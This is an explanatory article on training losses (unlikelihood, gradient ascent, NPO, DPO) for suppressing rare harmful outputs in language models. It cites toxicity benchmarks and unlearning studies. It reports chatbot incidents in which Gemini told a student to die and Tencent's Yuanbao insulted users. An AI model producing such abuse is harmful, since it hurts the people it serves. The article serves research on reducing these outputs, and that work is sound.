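# Training objectives for suppressing rare harmful continuations in language models

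## Why do rare harmful outputs survive ordinary training?

A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The text it produces after a prompt is called a continuation, or response. Developers can train a model to behave well on average, but it may still produce something harmful once in many thousands or millions of responses, partly because of the random drawing and partly because users' prompts vary so much. Research on suppressing rare harmful continuations tries to lower that frequency by changing the training objective, which is the number that training minimizes (a loss) or maximizes (a reward).

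In November 2024, a graduate student was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for help with homework on the problems of ageing adults. In the middle of an ordinary exchange, Gemini wrote "You are a waste of time and resources" and asked the student to die. CBS News published the message and a statement from Google in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Google acknowledged that the response broke its policies and said it had acted to prevent similar ones, but in its statement it did not say how often Gemini produces such text.

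Even a very low rate of harmful responses would matter at the scale on which people use language models. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*), and a year later OpenAI reported more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). If one response in a million is harmful, 2.5 billion responses a day include about 2,500 harmful ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the smaller example of a service that answers a million queries a day at the same rate. That service produces one harmful response a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

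### Ordinary training

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Exponentials are always positive, so the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and therefore every response has one too.

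Pretraining, which makes up most of a model's training, uses the next-token loss. At each position in a passage of real text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning does the same on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as good answers to typical questions. Neither stage has a term that penalises unwanted text, so a harmful response loses probability only because other responses gain it or because the model generalises from the good examples.

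Reinforcement learning brings in a judgment of quality. A reward model is a separate trained model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, and developers usually train it on people's preferences between responses. In a policy gradient method, the language model produces responses and training raises or lowers their probability according to the score. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, describe REINFORCE, one of the simplest and most common of these methods. It moves the model in the direction

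(r − b) ∇ log p(response | prompt)

averaged over sampled responses. Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ log p is the change in the model's internal numbers that most quickly makes the response likelier. A response that scores above the baseline gains probability, and one that scores below it loses some. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The group's average reward serves as the baseline, and the usual version also divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

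A model that chases reward without restraint tends to exploit mistakes in the reward model, or to collapse into odd and repetitive text. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution q to a distribution p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

It is zero when the two agree and grows as q favours outputs that p considers unlikely. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model in training to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. (Zhao and colleagues write the coefficient as 1/β.)

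### Two ways of being rare

The next-token loss and the expected reward are both averages, and so is the harm rate ε, the probability that a response is harmful:

ε = Σₓ P(x) · h(x)

P(x) is the share of prompts that are x, and h(x) is the probability that the model's response to x is harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls h(x) the prompt's elicitation probability.

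Very different models can have the same ε. Suppose a "spread" model is harmful with probability 10⁻⁶ on every prompt, while a "concentrated" model is safe on all prompts except one in a million, where it is certain to be harmful. Both have ε = 10⁻⁶. A user who gets a harmful reply from the spread model can ask again and will almost surely get a harmless one. With the concentrated model, every user who sends the bad prompt gets a harmful reply, however many times they ask. That harmful output is rare across all use, but on that prompt it is a confident error, meaning a wrong or harmful output to which the model gives high probability.

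Two measures defined by Jones and colleagues show how a test can miss this difference. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n prompts once. If the prompts are random draws, it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ for both models. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose h(x) exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is zero for the spread model and one in a million for the concentrated one.

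The concentrated model's harm rate, ε, is also less stable. If its bad prompt's share of traffic rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, ε rises a thousandfold even though the model hasn't changed. The spread model's rate would stay the same. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the same point about rare inputs in general, and add that people who search for jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) cause such shifts on purpose.

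Real models lie between these extremes. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. They first generated one response per request with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Four of the models gave a harmful response to between 0.3% and 1.6% of the requests, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, to 16.6%. They then sampled 10,000 responses to each request at random. Llama-3.1-8B now produced at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests, up from 1.6%, and the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, to 17.9%, up from 0.3%. So for many requests h(x) is small but not negligible. The size of the jump may be overstated, because an automatic judge decided what counted as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to about 63%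 of the requests even if every response were harmless.

Toxic outputs are also concentrated in certain prompts. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) tested two open models, LLaMA and OLMo, on 1,000 sentence openings, running each opening 100 times per model. OLMo's responses were toxic 0.6% of the time overall. One opening produced toxic text in 27 of 100 attempts with LLaMA, the highest count for that model, but in only 3 of 100 with OLMo. That is still five times OLMo's average, but the gap between the models suggests that a list of dangerous prompts for one model will transfer imperfectly to another.

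In January 2026, a user of Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asked for help with computer code and received insults, including "Get lost". Tencent attributed this to "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). But the user reported two such incidents within two hours, so something in that conversation had probably made abuse far more likely than it was on average. Perhaps it was the first insult, since a chatbot's earlier replies normally stay in the text from which it computes the next one. A few screenshots are not enough to estimate the probability. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that in February Yuanbao produced an obscenity instead of a New Year greeting for another user, which Tencent blamed on abnormal outputs in conversations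 of several turns.

### How little an average loss gains

A short calculation gives the most that ordinary training could gain by removing rare harm. Let p be the model's distribution over responses to some prompt, and let ε be the total probability of the harmful ones. Now build an ideal cleaned model q: delete every harmful response, and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add to one. For each harmless response y,

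q(y) = p(y) / (1 − ε)

The ratio q(y)/p(y) is therefore 1/(1 − ε) for every response that q can produce. The logarithm in the KL divergence is the same constant throughout, and the sum reduces to

KL(q‖p) = ln( 1 / (1 − ε) ) = −ln(1 − ε) = ε + ε²/2 + …

This is 0.01005 nats for ε = 10⁻² and 0.0000010000005 nats for ε = 10⁻⁶. The nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

This divergence is also a difference in loss. Suppose a developer has an unlimited supply of clean responses that follow q exactly. Removing all of the harm from the original model would lower its next-token loss on these responses, summed over each response, by only −ln(1 − ε) on average. If a typical response has a total loss of 200 nats and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is an improvement of one part in 200 million. Almost any small improvement in grammar or factual recall would lower the loss more.

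With many prompts, the gain becomes Σₓ P(x) · (−ln(1 − h(x))). For the spread model, this sum is still about 10⁻⁶. For a concentrated model with h(x) = 0.99 on its bad prompt, the loss on clean answers to that prompt is 4.6 nats too high. This is a strong training signal on that prompt, but the prompt has a probability of only 10⁻⁶, so the average over all prompts is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. The signal also exists only if the training data include the bad prompt with a good answer, and 100,000 examples drawn from ordinary use would include it with a probability of about 10%.

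The same arithmetic applies to reward. If a harmful response scores C points below a harmless one, removing all the harm raises the average reward by εC. At ε = 10⁻⁶, C would have to be 10,000 points for the gain to match a general improvement of 0.01 points in the other responses. Zhao and colleagues also note that a policy gradient directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the model samples it.

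KL(q‖p) is also what the KL penalty measures when p is the reference model and training arrives at q, so the penalty for removing the harmful outputs completely is only β × (−ln(1 − ε)), or about βε. At least where the harm is thinly spread, a harmless model is very close to the existing one by this measure, and the KL penalty does little to keep training from reaching it. Harmful outputs survive because ordinary training doesn't push strongly enough toward the harmless model.

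### RealToxicityPrompts

Early studies measured much higher rates. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested five models that had gone through pretraining but no safety training: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and two versions of CTRL, one set to produce web text and the other Wikipedia text. Each model generated 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens from only a start marker. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored each passage's toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for calling a text toxic. The average highest score in a batch passed 0.5 within 100 passages for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 passages for most of them. For GPT-2, the highest score in 100 passages averaged 0.65.

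GPT-2 produced at least one toxic passage in 33% of batches of 25 unprompted passages, which implies that about 1.6% of all passages were toxic. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training collection were toxic, as were 2.1% of those in an open imitation of that collection. A model that lowers its next-token loss on such a collection learns to reproduce some of the toxic text along with everything else.

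The main part of the study used about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. For 48% of the non-toxic openings, GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries. We can't calculate the harm rate ε from that figure alone, because it would be the same if every opening led to toxic text 2.6% of the time or if 48% of openings always did and the rest never did. In the second case, ε would be about 18 times as high.

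Gehman and colleagues also tried further ordinary next-token training on non-toxic documents. The share of unprompted batches containing a toxic passage fell from 33% to 9%, or from about 1.6% of passages to 0.4%. But the model still produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 59% of toxic openings, down from 88%.

These numbers depend on an imperfect classifier. On 100 passages from GPT-2, it agreed with the researchers' own judgments only 80% of the time, and such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, supports the earlier findings on the older models, with 4.2% of GPT-2's generations scoring above the 0.5 threshold. Fine-tuning to follow instructions has since lowered the rates, but not to zero, according to *Characterising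 Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers still use the prompts, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives 1,200 of the toxic ones to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### What makes the objective hard to design

At GPT-2's rate, 10,000 passages include about 160 toxic ones, which is plenty to start training against. At ε = 10⁻⁶, 10,000 responses will almost certainly include none. A developer who wanted 100 negative examples (responses that training should make less likely) would have to sample about 100 million responses. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 100,000 would return about 1,000 false alarms along with the 100 real cases, and training against false alarms teaches the model to avoid harmless text.

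Confident errors are also harder to remove. When harm sits in the improbable tail of a model's responses, a developer can delete it and scale up the rest, as in the calculation above. On a prompt where the model is certain to be harmful, there is no harmless response to scale up, so 1 − h(x) is zero and the scaling divides by zero. In practice a little probability always remains on other responses, but they may not be sensible answers. Safer sampling does not help either, because greedy decoding, which hides most of the spread model's harm, would select the confident error every time.

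A training objective can score individual tokens or whole responses. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶, so a one-in-a-million response can contain no surprising tokens. The models Gehman and colleagues tested produced toxic passages even when sampling was limited at each step to the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability. The harm also doesn't always lie in particular words. When the researchers barred GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and profanities, the share of unprompted batches with a toxic passage fell only from 33% to 27%. The message to the student in Michigan was made of everyday words, nearly all of which a model needs for other purposes. A token-level loss, computed separately for each token given the text before it, can act at an exact point in the response, but somebody has to decide which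 tokens to penalise. A sequence-level objective avoids that decision by giving the whole response one score, but it doesn't identify which tokens made the response harmful.

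## Which losses lower the probability of an unwanted token?

Suppose a developer has marked a token in a training text as harmful and wants the model to stop producing it at that point. The ordinary next-token loss would make the token more probable. Researchers have tried at least five alternatives. In each, p is the probability of the marked token given the text before it.

- Loss masking leaves the marked token out of the loss, though the model still reads it as part of the text.
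- Gradient ascent minimises log p, which is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed.
- Truncated gradient ascent does the same, but stops when p reaches a floor.
- The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). It is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches one.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gradient ascent with a weight that shrinks once the output has become much less probable than it was under the reference model.

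Masking is the mildest of these because it doesn't push p up or down. It can keep a model from learning an output it doesn't yet produce, but if the model already gives that output a high probability, masking leaves that probability high. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares its own method with a form of masking that also replaces the marked tokens, which are medical terms, with a placeholder.

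### How hard each loss pushes

The other losses all depend on p, and p depends on the marked token's own logit, z. Write S for the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the other tokens, so that p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + S). Differentiating gives

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

By the chain rule, the slope of a loss with respect to z is its slope with respect to p, multiplied by p(1 − p):

- gradient ascent, log p: (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p
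- unlikelihood, −log(1 − p): 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p
- the probability itself, p: 1 × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

A training step lowers z by the learning rate times this slope, so the slope measures how strongly the loss suppresses the token. The comparison includes p itself as a loss because p is the average penalty in reinforcement learning when a model loses one point of reward each time it samples the unwanted token.

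| Loss | Push on the logit | p = 0.999 | p = 0.5 | p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Unlikelihood | p | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Probability itself | p(1 − p) | 0.000999 | 0.25 | 0.00009999 |

When the model gives an unwanted token a probability close to 1, gradient ascent produces almost no gradient, while unlikelihood produces one about 1,000 times as large. When the token is already rare, gradient ascent produces a gradient about 10,000 times as large as unlikelihood does. Minimising the probability itself produces a small gradient in both cases.

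*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) shows the weakness of gradient ascent in practice. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. The model, a version of Llama-2 7B, had memorised a set of BBC news articles, so it gave many of their tokens probabilities close to one. Klochkov trained it with mean teacher, an optimiser that keeps the model close to a slowly moving average of its own recent versions. Gradient ascent and NPO hardly moved the model from its starting point, but the unlikelihood loss, which Klochkov calls "negative log-unlikelihood", moved it without help.

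The choice of optimiser matters a good deal. The usual optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, which hides much of the difference in the table. With AdamW, gradient ascent and NPO cut the overlap score between the model's completions and the real articles from 56.3 to 0.0, and unlikelihood cut it to 2.9. A loss that gives only a small gradient on confident errors can therefore still suppress them, at least when the training data contain many such errors.

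If the training text has a harmless token at that position, the ordinary loss on that token also lowers the unwanted token's logit. Its gradient with respect to that logit is p, the same as the gradient of the unlikelihood loss. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed the unlikelihood loss for language models and added it to the ordinary loss with a weight α, which makes the total gradient (1 + α)p. With α = 1, unlikelihood therefore doubles the effect of a harmless example in the same context. It is most useful where nobody can supply the harmless token, though neither loss does much to a token whose probability is 10⁻⁴.

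Unlikelihood also has a reputation for instability, which seems overstated for a single unwanted token. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2026 paper that derives the same push of p, traces the problem to the other tokens' logits. The loss raises each of them in proportion to its probability pⱼ times p/(1 − p), and that factor grows without bound as p approaches one. But the probabilities pⱼ shrink as the factor grows, and the upward pushes add up to exactly p, so their total never exceeds one.

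### Repeated steps

The differences between the losses grow over repeated training steps. The table gives the number of steps each loss takes for a single softmax with a learning rate of 1, where only the logit z changes.

| Loss | From 0.999 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 10⁻⁴ | From 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | about 1,000 | 11 | 5 |
| Unlikelihood | 8 | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |
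| Probability itself | about 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

When p is small, p is roughly exp(z)/S, so lowering z by some amount δ multiplies p by exp(−δ). Under gradient ascent with learning rate η, δ is close to η at every step. After t steps,

p ≈ p₀ exp(−ηt)

where p₀ is the starting probability. This is exponential decay, and nothing stops it. Under unlikelihood, δ is only ηp, so a step takes p to about p − ηp². That raises 1/p by about η, and therefore

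p ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + ηt)

which falls roughly as 1/t. Each further halving takes twice as many steps as the one before.

In a full softmax, the other logits rise while z falls, so the odds of the unwanted token fall between one and two times as fast as they would if only z changed. The factor is the same for all three losses, so the decay rates keep their form. Real step counts will differ from those in the table because a network uses the same parameters for many contexts.

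Truncated gradient ascent keeps the fast decay until the probability reaches a floor. The version that Glarou and Jaggi test stops penalizing a token once its probability falls below 1/V, the probability of a uniform guess over a vocabulary of V tokens. With 100,000 tokens the floor is 10⁻⁵, which the single softmax reaches 13 steps after passing 0.5. Whether this is low enough depends on the harm. If a slur had a probability of 10⁻⁵ at each of 500 positions, about 0.5% of responses would still contain it, and the loss would not reduce that further. The probability of a harmful sentence can fall far below 10⁻⁵, because the sentence needs many tokens in a row and the floor applies to each token separately.

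### How gradient ascent ruins a model

Gradient ascent minimises log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted token, and log p has no lower limit. Reducing p from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ lowers log p by 4.6 nats, as much as reducing it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, even though the model would almost never sample a token with probability 10⁻¹² anyway. If the ordinary loss on good text is added with equal weight to protect the model's other abilities, the total still improves when the reduction from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ raises the loss on good text by anything less than 4.6 nats. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that models produce after gradient ascent to this missing lower limit, and reports that it occurs even when the loss includes a term that encourages legible text.

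Gradient ascent causes damage by making large changes to the parameters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with a simple classifier in which each possible answer has a weight vector and its logit is the product of that vector with the input. Even when p is close to zero, each step moves the unwanted answer's vector by nearly the learning rate times the input vector, so the steps don't shrink as p falls. For networks with several layers, *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can diverge under gradient ascent. In its experiments, weights also grow excessively when ordinary training on good text accompanies the ascent. Such large changes affect much more than the marked token's probability, because other outputs depend on the same weights.

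Zhang and colleagues observed the collapse on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all of them, then tried to make it forget some. The goal was a model resembling one that never saw those authors. The researchers counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test of the difference gave a p-value above 0.05. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. With further training, the model's usefulness on other questions collapsed and its answers turned into gibberish. Stopping early can avoid this, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop.

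### The weight in negative preference optimization

NPO starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and keeps only the rejected one. With p as the current probability of the unwanted response and p_ref as its probability under the reference model, the loss is

(2/γ) log( 1 + (p/p_ref)^γ )

Here γ is a positive constant that Zhang and colleagues write as β. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

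W = 2p^γ / (p^γ + p_ref^γ)

At the start of training, p equals p_ref, so W = 1 and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. As p falls, so does W. With γ = 1, a response that has become 100 times less probable gets a weight of 0.02. With γ = 0.1, the same response gets a weight of 0.77, and the weight falls to 0.02 only when the response is 10²⁰ times less probable. For a response of 100 tokens, that requires each token to become only 37% less probable. As γ approaches zero, the weight stays near one and NPO becomes nearly the same as gradient ascent.

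The loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to this lower limit. The limit alone doesn't stop p from falling. In the single softmax, p/p_ref eventually falls as t raised to the power −1/γ, which matches unlikelihood's 1/t rate when γ = 1 and is much faster when γ is small. But the logit falls only with the logarithm of t, whereas gradient ascent lowers it by a fixed amount each step. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logistic regression. Under conditions that include nearly unrelated training examples, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to t under gradient ascent and to log t under NPO.

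On TOFU, only methods based on NPO achieved meaningful forgetting when the task was to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping the model useful. This combination also worked at 50% and 90% when the weight of the ordinary training was tuned.

NPO has an advantage over unlikelihood for rare harmful tokens because its push weakens as p falls relative to its starting value, while unlikelihood's push is weak whenever p is small. A token that starts at p = 10⁻⁴ gets an initial push of 0.9999 from NPO and 0.0001 from unlikelihood. NPO loses this advantage on a confident error. When p starts at 0.999, NPO's weight starts at one, so it pushes with the same 0.001 as gradient ascent, which is why it stalled in Klochkov's experiment.

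### Early uses of unlikelihood

Welleck and colleagues designed the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. At each position, they treated every earlier word in the passage as unwanted, except the correct next word. This requires no human labelling, but it also penalises many harmless words.

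Each model was given 50 words of an article and continued it for 100 more with greedy decoding. With ordinary training, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the continuations were repeats. The token-level unlikelihood loss lowered this to 28.3%, and also applying the loss to the model's own continuations lowered it to 5.8%. The rate in human text was 0.6%. The token-level loss raised perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.91. Human raters preferred the token-level model's text to the original model's only 57% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference.

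In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce contradictions in dialogue. This problem is closer to harmful content because whether a sentence contradicts an earlier one depends on its meaning. They took a dialogue model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences that people had helped label as consistent or contradictory, including about 110,000 contradictions. They used ordinary training on the consistent pairs and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictory replies.

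Before this training, contradictions had a lower average perplexity than neutral replies, which are acceptable (12.5 compared with 36.7), and the neutral reply had the lower perplexity in only 18% of comparisons. Afterwards, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9 and that of neutral replies was 39.4, and the neutral reply had the lower perplexity in 78% of comparisons. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

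The model had learned to judge a reply by its context as well as its words. When a speaker had said they did not like running, training raised the perplexity of the reply "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9. When the speaker had said they did like it, training lowered the perplexity of the same reply from 26.2 to 3.1. The effect was weaker in tests with whole conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5. These tests scored replies that the researchers supplied, so they don't measure how often the model contradicts itself when it writes freely.

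These results also show how a loss that decays as slowly as 1/t can be useful. Perplexities of 12.5 and 248.9 correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.08 and 0.004. This 20-fold drop takes a few hundred steps in the single softmax, and over a sentence of ten tokens it makes the sentence about 10¹³ times less probable. Unlikelihood can therefore nearly eliminate a particular sentence without making any of its tokens very rare. It is much less suited to a harm consisting of one improbable word. It also pushes hardest on the most predictable tokens in a sentence, which are often not the ones that make it harmful.

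Later work found a further defect in penalising many tokens at once. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, point out that the loss can then raise some of the tokens it should lower. With two unwanted tokens of probability p₁ and p₂, the push on the first is

p₁ (1 − p₂/(1 − p₂))

which turns negative when p₂ exceeds one half. The first token then gains probability until the second has fallen far enough. Putting the total into a single logarithm, −log(1 − p₁ − p₂), would avoid this, since the push on each token is then simply its own probability.

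Jiang and colleagues instead used a contrastive loss, which compares the logits of the unwanted tokens with that of the correct token and excludes all other logits. In their tests with GPT-2, 50.9% of four-token sequences were repeats after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.9% after token-level unlikelihood and 0.8% after the contrastive loss. Perplexity on passages of 512 tokens barely changed, but on passages of 50 tokens it rose from 26.0 to 64.0 under the contrastive loss, a large increase that the repetition rates don't reflect. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, added a policy gradient to unlikelihood. They suggested that this could help with toxicity, where a classifier can score a text but nobody has marked the offending tokens.

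### What researchers use now

Token-level unlikelihood is no longer a standard choice. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen current unlearning methods on TOFU, and none was plain unlikelihood. Nine were NPO or relatives of it, three were gradient-based, and two trained the model toward a chosen target distribution. Klochkov's paper shows, however, that unlikelihood still has uses.

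NPO's fading weight also has drawbacks. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each treated model on 20 of the examples it was meant to forget, and the model recovered much of the rest under all fourteen methods. They argue that NPO and similar losses stop suppressing the unwanted answers too early, which leaves those answers more competitive than they would be in a model that had never seen them. This can't be the whole explanation, because gradient-based methods without a fading weight mostly stopped at a similar point. NPO also left the 1-billion-parameter model with a utility score of 0.30, the second-lowest of any method, while several scored close to 0.60. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that both gradient ascent and NPO make models less useful and lead them to answer "I don't know" to questions they should be able to answer.

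Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that amounts to gradient ascent with a soft floor for each token. The push against an unwanted token depends on how far its lead over its strongest competitor exceeds the lead it has in a model that never saw the data. The push stays strong while the lead is above that level, however small p has become, and fades below it. Adding the remedy to the fourteen methods made suppression more durable, lowering the average overlap with the forgotten answers after the 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18. But average utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11, under a single evaluation procedure.

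*BLADE* (2026) trains the model to be uncertain about the next token. The gradient becomes exactly zero once the distribution's entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, reaches a set fraction of its maximum. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) keeps gradient ascent but adds safe answers to the loss, which gives training a sensible target. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) gives more weight to the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge, such as names and attributes, on the grounds that the other tokens contribute mostly noise.

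Nearly all of this work is about making models forget facts or documents. Developers have the text they want forgotten, and the model often knows it well. A harmful response that appears once in a million may be neither available to developers nor memorised by the model. The standard of success also differs. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that answers "I don't know" too often fails to imitate one that never saw the data, but may be acceptable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable content.

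Glarou and Jaggi used plain gradient ascent during pretraining, taking one ascent step after every 50 ordinary steps. This balanced suppression and general ability better than truncated gradient ascent or any of five other losses. They suggest that the ordinary steps keep reinforcing useful predictions while the ascent steps suppress unwanted ones. Their comparison used a small model, with 113 million parameters, and they repeated only part of it at 224 million.

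## Where does the probability go when an output is pushed down?

The losses in the previous section determine which token should become less likely, but not what should replace it. Probabilities at each position add to one, so other tokens gain the probability that the unwanted token loses. In the ideal cleaned model described earlier, the probability of every harmless output grows by the same factor. Gradient ascent instead favours the token that is already most likely, and it can take probability away from the others.

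### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model gives four next tokens the probabilities below, and D is the unwanted one. One step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 lowers D's logit by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit's change, then divided by the sum of these products, which is 2.00.

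| Token | Before | Change in logit | Before dividing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 1.780 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.174 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

A gained 0.090, but only 0.008 of that came from D. The rest came from B and C, whose probabilities nearly halved although nothing was wrong with them. Because of the division by 2.00, only a token with a probability above 0.69 could gain from this step. If the step had lowered only D's logit, A, B and C would have kept their proportions, with probabilities of 0.805, 0.151 and 0.040.

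*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proves for a simple classifier that pushing down an output always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely of the other outputs. The paper calls this the squeezing effect. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few outputs, as it usually is in a pretrained language model.

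The transfer of probability from the other outputs to the most likely one is also stronger when the suppressed output was already unlikely. Suppose D starts at 0.50 instead, and A, B and C at 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02. The same step takes D to 0.301 and the others to 0.593, 0.086 and 0.0203, so D loses enough probability for all three to gain. A rare token has almost no probability to lose, yet gradient ascent still lowers its logit by nearly the maximum amount, so A's gain has to come mostly from B and C.

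If a rare response's tokens each have a probability near 0.5, the first training steps resemble the milder example. The squeezing begins later, once training has made those tokens unlikely and keeps pushing their probability down.

Using a different loss on the same token doesn't change where the probability goes. The unlikelihood loss, NPO and the token's probability p all depend on the logits only through p, so their gradients point in the same direction as that of gradient ascent and differ only in length. Unlikelihood squeezes less in a single step on a rare token because it barely changes that token's probability.

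Whether squeezing is dangerous depends on what A is. If A begins a refusal, the model becomes safer and less varied. If A is a confident error, suppressing D makes harm more likely, because the combined probability of A and D rises from 0.81 to 0.89.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers often suppress bad responses by training on pairs, so the probability taken from the rejected response can move to the preferred one. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Suan* (2026) recounts how DPO is derived by combining the KL-penalised reward objective with a standard model of human preferences.

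The distribution that maximises that objective is proportional to p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward of response y and β is the KL coefficient. Rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) + constant

where the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The constant cancels in the subtraction, and the negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss:

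−log σ( β log( p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺) ) − β log( p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻) ) )

The developer therefore needs no separate reward model. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response y⁺ and lowers that of the rejected response y⁻, weighting both terms by β(1 − a), where a is the value of σ in the loss. The weight shrinks as the gap between the two log-probabilities grows.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10, then the preferred one falls to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.0001. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489. The combined probability of the two responses falls from 0.20 to about 0.01, and the other 0.19 moves to responses that do not appear in the loss.

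*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

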